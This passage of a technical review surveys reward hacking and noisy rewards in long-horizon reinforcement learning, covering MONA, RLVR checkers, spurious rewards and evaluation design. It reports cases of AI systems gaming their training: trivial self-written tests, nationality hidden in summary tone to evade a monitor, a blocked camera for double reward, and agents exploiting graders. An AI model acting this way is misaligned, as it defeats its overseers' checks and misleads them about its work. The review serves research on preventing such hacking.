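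A penalty that keeps a policy near a safe starting point also discourages improvements that lie far from it. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a safe policy in a version without the exploit, a hacking policy on the proxy reward, and a good policy on the true reward. They then tested whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would give the good policy the highest score of the three when the penalty was subtracted from the proxy reward.

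Sometimes no penalty weight makes the good policy score best. The weight must be small enough that the good policy's extra reward outweighs the penalty for its distance from the safe policy, and large enough that the hacking policy scores worse than the good one. Suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 0, the good one earns 2 at a distance of 2, and the hacking one earns 10 at a distance of 4. The good policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below 1, and beats the hacking one only if it is above 4.

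This kind of conflict was common. When the policies chose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, a suitable weight existed in all ten runs of one grid world and in no runs of the other three, for both the chi-squared and KL penalties. When the policies instead took the action with the highest estimated value 95% of the time and a random action otherwise, a suitable chi-squared weight existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs across the four worlds. In the world with 0%, a switch makes worthless rocks appear ten times as valuable as diamonds.

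Opryshko and colleagues ranked policies they had already trained and did not train any with the penalty. Training with it might have found a different policy that was both safe and better than the starting point. Their result is also consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem. A strong enough penalty can stop a policy from becoming worse than the base policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will both satisfy the bound and be much better.

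Their own method checks experience before the agent learns from it. When a reward differs from the agent's prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks. But the method needs initial data free of hacking, and it cannot reject an exploit that the agent's reward estimate already favours.

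In a bandit setting, a chi-squared penalty on action probabilities also limits changes in occupancy (how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there), so it can guarantee a lower bound on the true reward. This finding did not hold in sequential tasks, where a small change in actions can lead to very different states. Penalising changes in occupancy restores the lower bound, but may leave the policy little room to improve.

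### Keeping the optimisation to one step

Another approach is to keep the agent in a long task but train each action as if it were a bandit problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward.

For each action, the agent receives the immediate reward from the environment plus an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Training ignores all rewards from later steps. Even if the overseer wouldn't recognise a trick that brings reward later, the agent therefore gains nothing by setting it up unless the overseer approves of the first step.

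The overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn. In the two-turn tutoring session, asking first is worth 2.6 and telling first is worth 2. An overseer who believed a question had half its true chance of making the student ready would forecast 1.8 for asking first, so training would teach the tutor to tell first. Ordinary reinforcement learning would discover from experience that asking first is better.

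Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on two two-step tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded for it according to how many of those tests it passed. A separate model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. The policy trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

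In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. In this artificial dataset, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without knowing the applicant's nationality.

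The third test was a grid world with a limit of 50 steps. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the released results. In those results, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera this way in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. An agent trained with MONA never did so and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

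The approval in that grid world came from the exact values of a policy that already behaved well. Heath replaced it with learned classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best learned version still produced no hacking, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low figure may be due more to short training than to poor approval. An agent that rarely completes the task also has few opportunities to hack.

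Approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the policy learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and hacking returned. Showing raters simulated outcomes, as in RLHS, could let a policy influence its approval in the same way in longer tasks, even though it helped make sales chats less misleading.

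MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the second step of the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge on its own.

MONA can lose a lot of performance when the best strategy is one that people would not foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer who shared that view would have withheld approval, and MONA would probably never have taught the move. If the overseer had perfect foresight, MONA would find the best policy, and if approval were based on an expert's values, it would do at least as well as the expert. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because the risks did not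 yet justify the loss in performance.

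## Robustness to wrong or noisy rewards

Over-optimisation depends on errors that a policy can find and repeat. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, and in a bandit setting even frequent ones may only slow training. This distinction matters most for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key or running a program against unit tests. These checks take little compute but are imperfect. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", and a faulty program may pass a short list of tests.

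### Why random errors preserve rankings

Let p be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and q the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. If both rates are the same whatever the policy does, a policy with a true success rate of s earns an average reward of

s × (1 − q) + (1 − s) × p = p + (1 − p − q) × s

Suppose a binary reward marks a failure as a success with probability p and a success as a failure with probability q. As long as p + q is below 1, the policy with the higher true success rate also earns the higher average reward. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 produce average rewards of 0.45 and 0.52. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, so it takes about twice as many samples to tell the two policies apart.

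The argument fails if the error rates depend on behaviour. Suppose a third policy succeeds only 30% of the time, but its writing style gets 60% of its failures past the checker. Its average reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66, so training selects it over both of the better policies.

Random errors can also lower the final result when training includes a KL penalty, because they shrink the differences in reward but not the penalty. In the earlier example, with two replies worth 1 and 0 and a penalty weight of 1, the best policy picks the better reply 73% of the time. With the error rates above, the gap in average reward falls from 1 to 0.7, and the best policy picks the better reply 67% of the time.

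Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how such errors affect GRPO, treating the different kinds of solution a model can write as the arms of a bandit. They write J for 1 − p − q. If b is the share of bad solutions, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the observed rewards, then b changes at a rate of

−η × (J/σ) × b² × (1 − b)²

Bad solutions die out when J is positive and take over when J is negative. When J is 0, there is no systematic change. So if J is positive and the model sometimes writes a good solution at the start, noise affects how fast the model learns but not the final result. The delay can still be long. Late in training, b shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time, if the checker never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. To cut b to a tenth, training time must increase about threefold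 in the first case and tenfold in the second.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, and performance changed direction at J = 0 as predicted. But the noisy runs didn't catch up with the clean one within two passes over the data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

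### The dispute over single replies

A reward decided by coin toss has p = q = 0.5, so J is 0 and the model should learn nothing. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that coin-toss rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Correct labels raised it by 29.1 points. Even rewarding the model for matching wrong answers, taken from its own most common responses, raised it by 24.1 points.

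The rewards seem to have strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with each of the spurious rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Llama and OLMo models, which have different habits, mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

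A random reward doesn't favour code, so something else must have favoured it. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change the policy. Clipping can strengthen behaviour that was already common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how random the policy is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points to the prompts. In its experiments, OLMo-2 models trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens reached very different accuracy depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

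The model may also have seen the test problems during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues' weaker rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct labels had a clear advantage.

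Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some labels treated as wrong were correct. Of the 20 they checked by hand, 8 were correct, usually because the problem had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. With the help of GPT-5 Pro, they removed 16.4% of the labels and trained the same model on the rest. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

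The two papers' measurements are closer than their titles suggest. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on wrong labels scored 5.0 points lower than training on correct ones, so cleaning the data widened the gap by about 4 points. Shao and colleagues emphasise the large gain over the untrained model, whereas Zhu and Kang emphasise the shortfall relative to training on correct labels. Zhu and Kang also found that the model trained on wrong labels did up to 6.1% worse than the untrained one when allowed several attempts per problem, which single-attempt accuracy does not show.

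They then repeated the comparison with ordinary human mistakes. Out of 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, they had to correct 372. Five models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for code. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and sometimes reversed every test result for every reply to a problem. When they did this 20% of the time, the average reward on 90 other problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the result without reversals. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially. With so few test problems and training runs, the 20% result is also compatible with a loss of 2.9 points.

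The grouping of the errors also mattered. The table shows the final reward when 10% of test results were reversed in different patterns. Several rows come from only one or two runs.

| What is reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all replies to a problem | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all replies | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one reply | 0.863 | 0.835 |
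| One test for one reply | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Reversing every reward in a group does comparatively little harm because of how GRPO assigns credit. The reversal exactly flips the sign of each reply's credit, so if it happens a fraction p of the time, the average credit is 1 − 2p times the correct credit. At 20% noise, each reply still gets 60% of the correct credit on average. Errors in the rewards of single replies instead change how the replies rank within the group.

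Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the results. The final reward was 0.869 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising, which looks like over-optimisation. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted many more wrong ones.

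### What explains the disagreement

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. In one controlled arithmetic experiment they review, training with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" resulted in a true accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it. In Plesner and colleagues' tests, the reversals were random, so a policy could not learn to exploit them.

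Those reversals also changed each time a problem came up, so they tended to average out. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels stayed attached to the same problems and were mistakes the model already tended to make, so each pass over the data could reinforce them. The formula for random errors does not cover this case, because whether the checker accepts a wrong answer depends on which wrong answer it is. The corrections for random errors that Zhu and Kang tried did no better than ordinary GRPO.

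A wrong label that the model never produces does a different kind of harm, because every reply to that problem scores zero and GRPO learns nothing from it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, replaced some of the labels on 800 maths problems with strings that Qwen3-4B was unlikely to write. After training, the model averaged 44.5% on six benchmarks with a tenth of the labels replaced and 36.1% with half replaced, compared with 24.8% before training. They then overwrote a label with the model's most common answer once that answer had become steadily more frequent. This raised the average with half the labels replaced to 44.9%.

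Robustness to wrong rewards depends partly on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by about 4 points, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 training studies in their review, 44 used a Qwen model. Researchers still dispute why spurious rewards help some models, but the case for checking for wrong labels before training doesn't depend on the answer.

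### One judgement of a long task

The formula for random errors doesn't include the horizon. If a checker judges a whole trajectory once, and its error rates depend only on whether the trajectory succeeded, the formula applies to 50 environment steps as well as to one. In longer tasks, though, the error rates are more likely to also depend on the agent's behaviour. The agent has more ways to reach a state that merely looks successful, and a checker that is given only the final state can't detect how the agent got there.

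Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that wrong rewards are common in agent tasks. In a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an attacker that could revise its attempts found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests for 28.5% of tasks. In tool-use tasks graded by scripts, 13 leading models exploited the grader in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Making the graders more robust cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. These studies tested graders and already trained models but did not train agents on the faulty rewards.

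Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did. Their agent, UI-TARS, works from screenshots and acts by clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging. At the end of each task, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model looked at the instruction and the final screenshot and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Training with PPO used either this raw judgement or a corrected reward,

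(judgement − p) / (1 − p − q)

where the judgement is 1 or 0. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, an accepted trajectory earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. These average out to 1 for true successes and 0 for failures. Sumyk and Kosovan estimated p and q separately for each operating system, using a third of their 7,560 tasks that they had kept out of training.

The table gives success rates on three benchmarks. The researchers trained either one agent for all three operating systems or a separate agent for each.

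| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw judgement, one agent | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected reward, one agent | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw judgement, separate agents | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected reward, separate agents | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Every form of training helped, even where the judge was poor. On Linux, the judge rejected about 52% of successes and accepted about 25% of failures, so J was only 0.23, yet training on its raw judgements raised success on OSWorld by 10 to 13 points. Sumyk and Kosovan write in their conclusion that raw rewards slightly hurt performance on OSWorld, but this contradicts their own results.

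It is less clear why the correction helped. It subtracts a constant from every reward and multiplies the result by another constant, so it cannot change which policy has the highest expected success on a given task. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this makes no difference to policy-gradient methods in expectation. The larger rewards may have strengthened the updates. Discounting may also have helped, since a negative final reward lowers the return less the later it arrives. Differences between training runs could also account for some of the gain.

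The experiment has no run with true rewards, so it can't show how much the judge's errors reduce the agent's performance. It also doesn't vary the number of steps. The correction assumes fixed error rates, but these may change as the agent improves and reaches new kinds of screens.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), an earlier study of sequential tasks with rare rewards, examined false positives and false negatives separately. Its agents received extra rewards from vision-language models, which sometimes rewarded states other than the intended goal. Such false positives reduced the final training score more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues' bandit experiments suggest the same, though the tasks are too different for a matched test.

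In single-turn training, moderate random noise in the reward lowers some models' final performance by only a few points. It is *not tested* whether the drop is equally small in long tasks, because no study appears to have trained the same agent with clean and noisy rewards at several horizons. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, list training with agentic checkers as an open problem and do not include Sumyk and Kosovan's experiment.

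### A check at every step

Checking each step can reject more correct trajectories than a single judgement at the end, because false negatives compound. Suppose a trajectory earns a reward only if every step passes, and the checker independently rejects each correct step 5% of the time. A perfect 20-step trajectory then has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of passing. The table also shows the chance that a trajectory with one wrong step passes if the checker accepts 5% of wrong steps.

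| Environment steps | All steps correct | One step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.03% |

A perfect trajectory remains 19 times as likely to pass as one with a single mistake, so the rule still favours the right behaviour, but almost no trajectories pass. If GRPO sampled eight perfect 100-step trajectories, all eight would have a 95% chance of failing the check together, and the model would then learn nothing from them. A single final check with the same error rate would pass 95% of perfect trajectories, whatever their length.

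As with an agent's own mistakes, the calculation changes if the checker's errors cluster. If the checker always rejects one way of writing a date and makes few other errors, more of the perfect trajectories pass than if its errors were scattered, but the agent learns to avoid a harmless date format.

Adding up the step scores avoids the multiplication, but false positives then add p to the average score at every step. This favours long episodes, as the learned scores for short segments described earlier also do. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2 again, an agent that finishes in 10 steps, 8 of them correct, scores 10 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.6 on average. One that wanders for 50 steps and gets 5 right scores 50 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5. The worse agent scores higher even though the errors are random. Subtracting p from every step score would fix this, but only if the developers know p accurately, because an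 error of 0.05 in the estimate adds up to 2.5 points over 50 steps.

In a bandit setting, random reward errors preserve the ranking of policies as long as the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1. In sequential tasks, this finding *held under a stated condition*. The checker must judge each trajectory once, with error rates that depend only on whether the trajectory succeeded. If developers add up step scores instead, the errors must be random at every step, and either all episodes must have the same length or the developers must subtract the false-positive rate from each step's score.

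### When long tasks make wrong rewards less harmful

Under some conditions, agents in sequential tasks tolerate rewards that are entirely wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents offline on stored trajectories, replacing the true reward with zero, random numbers, or its negative. In about 16,000 training runs with five algorithms, many agents still learned good behaviour. On one task, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, some agents trained on wrong rewards did better than those trained on the true one.

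The algorithm and the data together produce this result. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low value to actions whose consequences the data don't cover. The agent therefore tries to stay in familiar situations for the whole episode, a tendency the researchers call a survival instinct. The data are also helpfully biased. The hopping robot's episodes ended when it fell, so the longest stored trajectories were mostly the best ones. To stay within the data for a long time, the agent had to stay upright.

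Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm trained on any reward from a given class will find a nearly optimal policy, provided that every policy that does well on that reward and stays within the data is also nearly optimal for the true reward. The result depends heavily on this condition. In a running task where every stored episode lasted exactly 1,000 steps, staying within the data did not separate good running from bad, and agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that had collected the data. Data from many different policies usually helps an agent trained on the correct reward, but it made wrong rewards more harmful because it gave agents more ways to stay within the data.

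The same mechanism gives little protection in a bandit setting. With only one action per episode, staying within the data means choosing an action that someone has tried in that context. If the reward were negated, a pessimistic learner would choose the worst of those actions. To be safe from any wrong reward, it would need a dataset in which nearly every recorded action was already close to the best. Li and colleagues note that in long tasks, choosing familiar actions one at a time isn't enough to stay within the data. An action may appear in the data and still lead to a situation where the data stop, for instance because a supervisor stepped in to prevent an accident.

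Agents that collect their own data don't have this protection, because they explore beyond any fixed dataset. The computer-use agents and the single-turn models in the RLVR experiments learned from their own attempts, so the survival instinct can't explain why they tolerated errors. It does make offline results harder to interpret, because an offline agent that performs well with a noisy reward may have learned mainly from which trajectories were in the data. Li and colleagues therefore recommend also training the agent with deliberately wrong rewards and comparing the results.

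## What evidence a claim about long tasks needs

Nobody can give a trustworthy figure for the share of bandit findings that survive in long tasks, because researchers don't choose findings to retest at random and don't publish every result. The case for a new multi-turn method is stronger if the one-step baseline fails, so researchers proposing one have a reason to pick tasks where it does. A team that finds that a one-step method works on a long task has little to write about.

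Suppose 80 of 100 findings survive, and researchers publish 20% of the survivals and 80% of the failures. The literature will then contain 16 of each, and the survival rate will look like 50%. Publication bias can also make the rate look too high, for instance if a company prefers to report that the method it already uses still works.

Other fields show how strong such selection can be. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics. Of these, 76 reported beating a standard numerical method, but 60 of the 76 had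 used a weak version of it for comparison. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven.

The same problem has appeared in reinforcement learning for language models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had under-reported the model's accuracy before training. Some of the reported gains may therefore reflect only better formatting of answers. But suspecting a weak baseline doesn't prove that a reported gain is false. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) compared low-compute baselines with published language-model methods for classifying items in networks. One baseline came within 3 points of the best published result, or beat it, on 15 of 24 tasks. The published method was still significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where Podstawski could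 test the difference.

Counting findings is also difficult because one paper may contain several. For example, small imitation errors cause small losses when a policy can match the expert's actions exactly, but they can cause very large losses when actions are continuous. These two results could be counted as one case or as two.

Even a random sample would leave wide uncertainty. If 5 of 10 findings survived, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 24% to 76%. With 20 out of 40, it would still run from 35% to 65%.

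Researchers could remove much of the selection by fixing the horizons, methods and measures before a test and publishing the result whatever it is. Less strictly, they could write the protocol first and log every later change with its date, as Podstawski did.

### Matched tests at several horizons

A matched test is more informative with three or more horizons than with two, because two points aren't enough to tell a steady decline from a sudden drop. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) is a good model. Its "combination lock" task is a row of H states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The researchers varied H from 256 to 4,096 and compared two versions of a method that learns Q-values from stored data. One updates each estimate from the estimate one step later, and the other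 from the estimate 64 steps later.

A longer lock has more correct Q-values to memorise, but they are the same for both versions, so this affects both equally. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock grew. Its Q-values were also much further from the correct values, even though both versions fitted their own training targets about equally well. This suggests that errors accumulate as they pass from one estimate to the next. The experiment tested value estimates, but the same design would work for learned rewards.

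A matched test can also show that the horizon makes no difference. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) simulates a bricklayer's career in which damage accumulates over time. The experiment trained policies on episodes of 13, 20, 30 or 49 steps, with ten random seeds for each length and all other settings fixed. It tested every policy on the full 49 steps, so differences in test length could not hide or create an effect. At every training length, six to eight of the ten runs settled into the same poor strategy.

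Researchers should set length through task design instead of sorting runs by their observed length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. Sorting by observed length would put those runs in the long group and make length look like the cause of the failures.

The limit on steps also affects the success rate. When Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on quests that needed four steps, it succeeded 55% of the time with a limit of six steps and 88% with a limit of sixteen. A matched test should therefore scale the limit with the task or report results for several limits.

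### One change at a time

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too. Wang and Ammanabrolu also quadrupled the numbers of rooms and objects while keeping the quests at four steps, and success after training fell from 88% to 51%. If they had also lengthened the quests, the whole decline would have looked like an effect of the longer horizon.

*UltraHorizon* (2025) shows how hard it is to separate a task's length from how much there is to work out. Its agents had unlimited attempts to discover hidden rules, and their score fell from 34.4 out of 100 with one rule to 5.62 with five. The paper attributes the fall to the longer horizon, but each extra rule is also one more thing to work out. The two-word summary experiment described earlier also changed more than the length. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), by contrast, agents still did poorly when the task was shortened. No model running the simulated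 business finished with more cash than it started with, even when the simulation lasted 50 days instead of 500.

At least four properties deserve separate tests.

| Property | How to change it alone | Bandit finding it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Add steps but keep the rules, actions and range of total reward | Small imitation errors cause small losses |
| Randomness of transitions | Let a simulated user give one fixed answer to each message, or choose among several | A policy can replace a reward model |
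| Delay of feedback | Give the same total reward step by step, or all at the end | One label per episode is enough |
| Source of roll-ins | Start from stored or newly generated histories of the same length | Better replies to logged contexts improve the deployed policy |

The last three properties make no difference in a one-step task, so testing them requires a baseline with several steps. Researchers can start from a moderately long task with all four properties present and remove them one at a time, which takes five conditions. Testing every combination of the four properties at two levels each takes sixteen. The five-condition design can miss effects that depend on two properties together, so researchers should separately test any pair that seems to matter.

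This control makes the task less realistic, since real users don't always give the same answer. A result from such a task needs to be confirmed in a more natural one.

### Testing what the trained policy does

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of examples poorly predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models and found that the highest score did not ensure the best policy after training. Results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

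*CriticHack* (2026) describes a robotics reward model that recognised the task in an instruction but not which object the instruction named, so a robot could earn a high reward for acting on the wrong object. The paper recommends testing a reward model on attempts by the policy it will train and tracking success with a measure that doesn't depend on the reward.

The timing of the test also matters. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained judge reached a quality rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542. The choice of judge would therefore depend on whether peak scores or scores at step 460 were compared. Papers should report quality throughout training, as Baldo and colleagues did for their counselling policy. The main expense is new judgements of fresh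 trajectories at several points in training.

### Retraining a fresh policy

A policy that performs well doesn't show that its learned reward is right, because the reward may have worked only for that policy's path through training. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the learned reward, training a new policy on it from scratch, and scoring the new policy with the true reward. They had first called for more such tests at NeurIPS in 2022.

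In the main experiment, a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, learned from 2,000 comparisons between short segments of behaviour. The experiment varied how long the original policy trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and five new policies were trained on each. Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse.

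McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained policy supplies comparisons almost entirely between good segments, so the reward model learns little about how to get from bad behaviour to good. An untrained policy needs to learn this. Someone who looked only at the original policy would have preferred the rewards that worked worst for a new policy.

The effect depends on the task and the reward model. It did not appear in a small grid world. In a larger one, some new policies earned almost nothing when trained on a single reward network. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues caution that these remedies may not work at larger scale.

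*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the test to the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators described earlier. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were nearly optimal in all three. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Retraining should therefore vary the length of training as well as the seed. It should also vary the learning algorithm, because Booth, Knox and colleagues found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that hand-written rewards can be overfitted to one algorithm and its settings.

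This test needs more computation but no new human judgements. It matters most when developers plan to reuse a reward. If they will deploy only the original policy and discard the reward, a failure in retraining may do no harm.

### Listing the assumptions that fail

A team that relies on a theorem should list the assumptions that the long task breaks. For example, a team that trains a customer-service agent with DPO should list deterministic transitions, because customers may answer the same message in different ways.

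The team can then estimate how much the broken assumption matters. It could sample twenty customer answers to the same message, play each conversation to the end several times, and compare the average outcomes. If the averages are close, luck in the customer's answers probably biases DPO very little. If they differ widely, a method that averages over outcomes would be safer. Making the list takes almost no work, and a check like this takes far less work than training a model.

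### How many comparisons and runs

To claim that a method's advantage shrinks as tasks get longer, researchers must show that the gap between two methods is smaller at the long horizon than at the short one. This compares two differences, so it combines the uncertainty of four win rates instead of two.

When win rates are near 50%, each comparison has a variance of 0.25. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two methods needs about

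n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.25) / d²

independent comparisons. For a gap of 2 percentage points, d is 0.02 and n is about 9,800. To detect a change of size d in the gap between two horizons, the sum includes four variances:

n = 7.85 × (4 × 0.25) / d²

This gives about 19,600 comparisons for each method at each horizon, or 78,400 in all.

| Size to detect | Gap at one horizon: comparisons per method | Change in the gap: comparisons per method at each horizon |
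|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 10 points | 390 | 785 |

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses a simpler approximation, 16 × (standard deviation)² / gap² for each method, which gives 10,000 for a 2-point gap. Giving both methods the same tasks can reduce these numbers, because differences in task difficulty then partly cancel.

These calculations cover uncertainty about particular trained policies, but they don't show whether another training run would give the same result. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore treats the training run, identified by its random seed, as the unit of replication. Twenty thousand conversations with one policy can measure that policy precisely, but they test the training method only once.

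Results from only a few training runs can be badly misleading. *CRAX* (2026) trained each of its baseline methods with 20 seeds on eight robot-control tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the interval narrower than it was with all 20.

Scores vary even when nobody retrains the agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repairs. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about 9 runs per agent. By the same calculation, detecting a 2-point change in that difference from short to long tasks takes about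 18 runs per agent at each length. Repeated attempts usually diverged within the first 1% of their text, so Bjarnason and colleagues expect scores to vary more on longer tasks. If so, long-horizon tests need the most runs, but the study didn't vary task length to check.

*SERO* (2026) shows how easily a change in the gap can mislead. The paper adds a training method to agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. On one set of tasks, the method raised success by 8.3 points for plans of up to five steps and by only 0.1 points for plans of seven or more. If the published ± figures are standard deviations across independent runs, this apparent 8.2-point drop in the method's advantage has a standard deviation of about 9 points per run, and even an average over three runs would have a standard error of about 5 points. On the other set of tasks, the method added 6.2 points on short plans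 and 3.8 on long ones.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that results varied more between settings than between seeds with the same settings. In one *CRAX* task, changing a single setting raised three methods' scores from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a rival method. A baseline may therefore fail on long tasks mainly because its settings were chosen for short ones. Each method needs the same tuning budget at every horizon.

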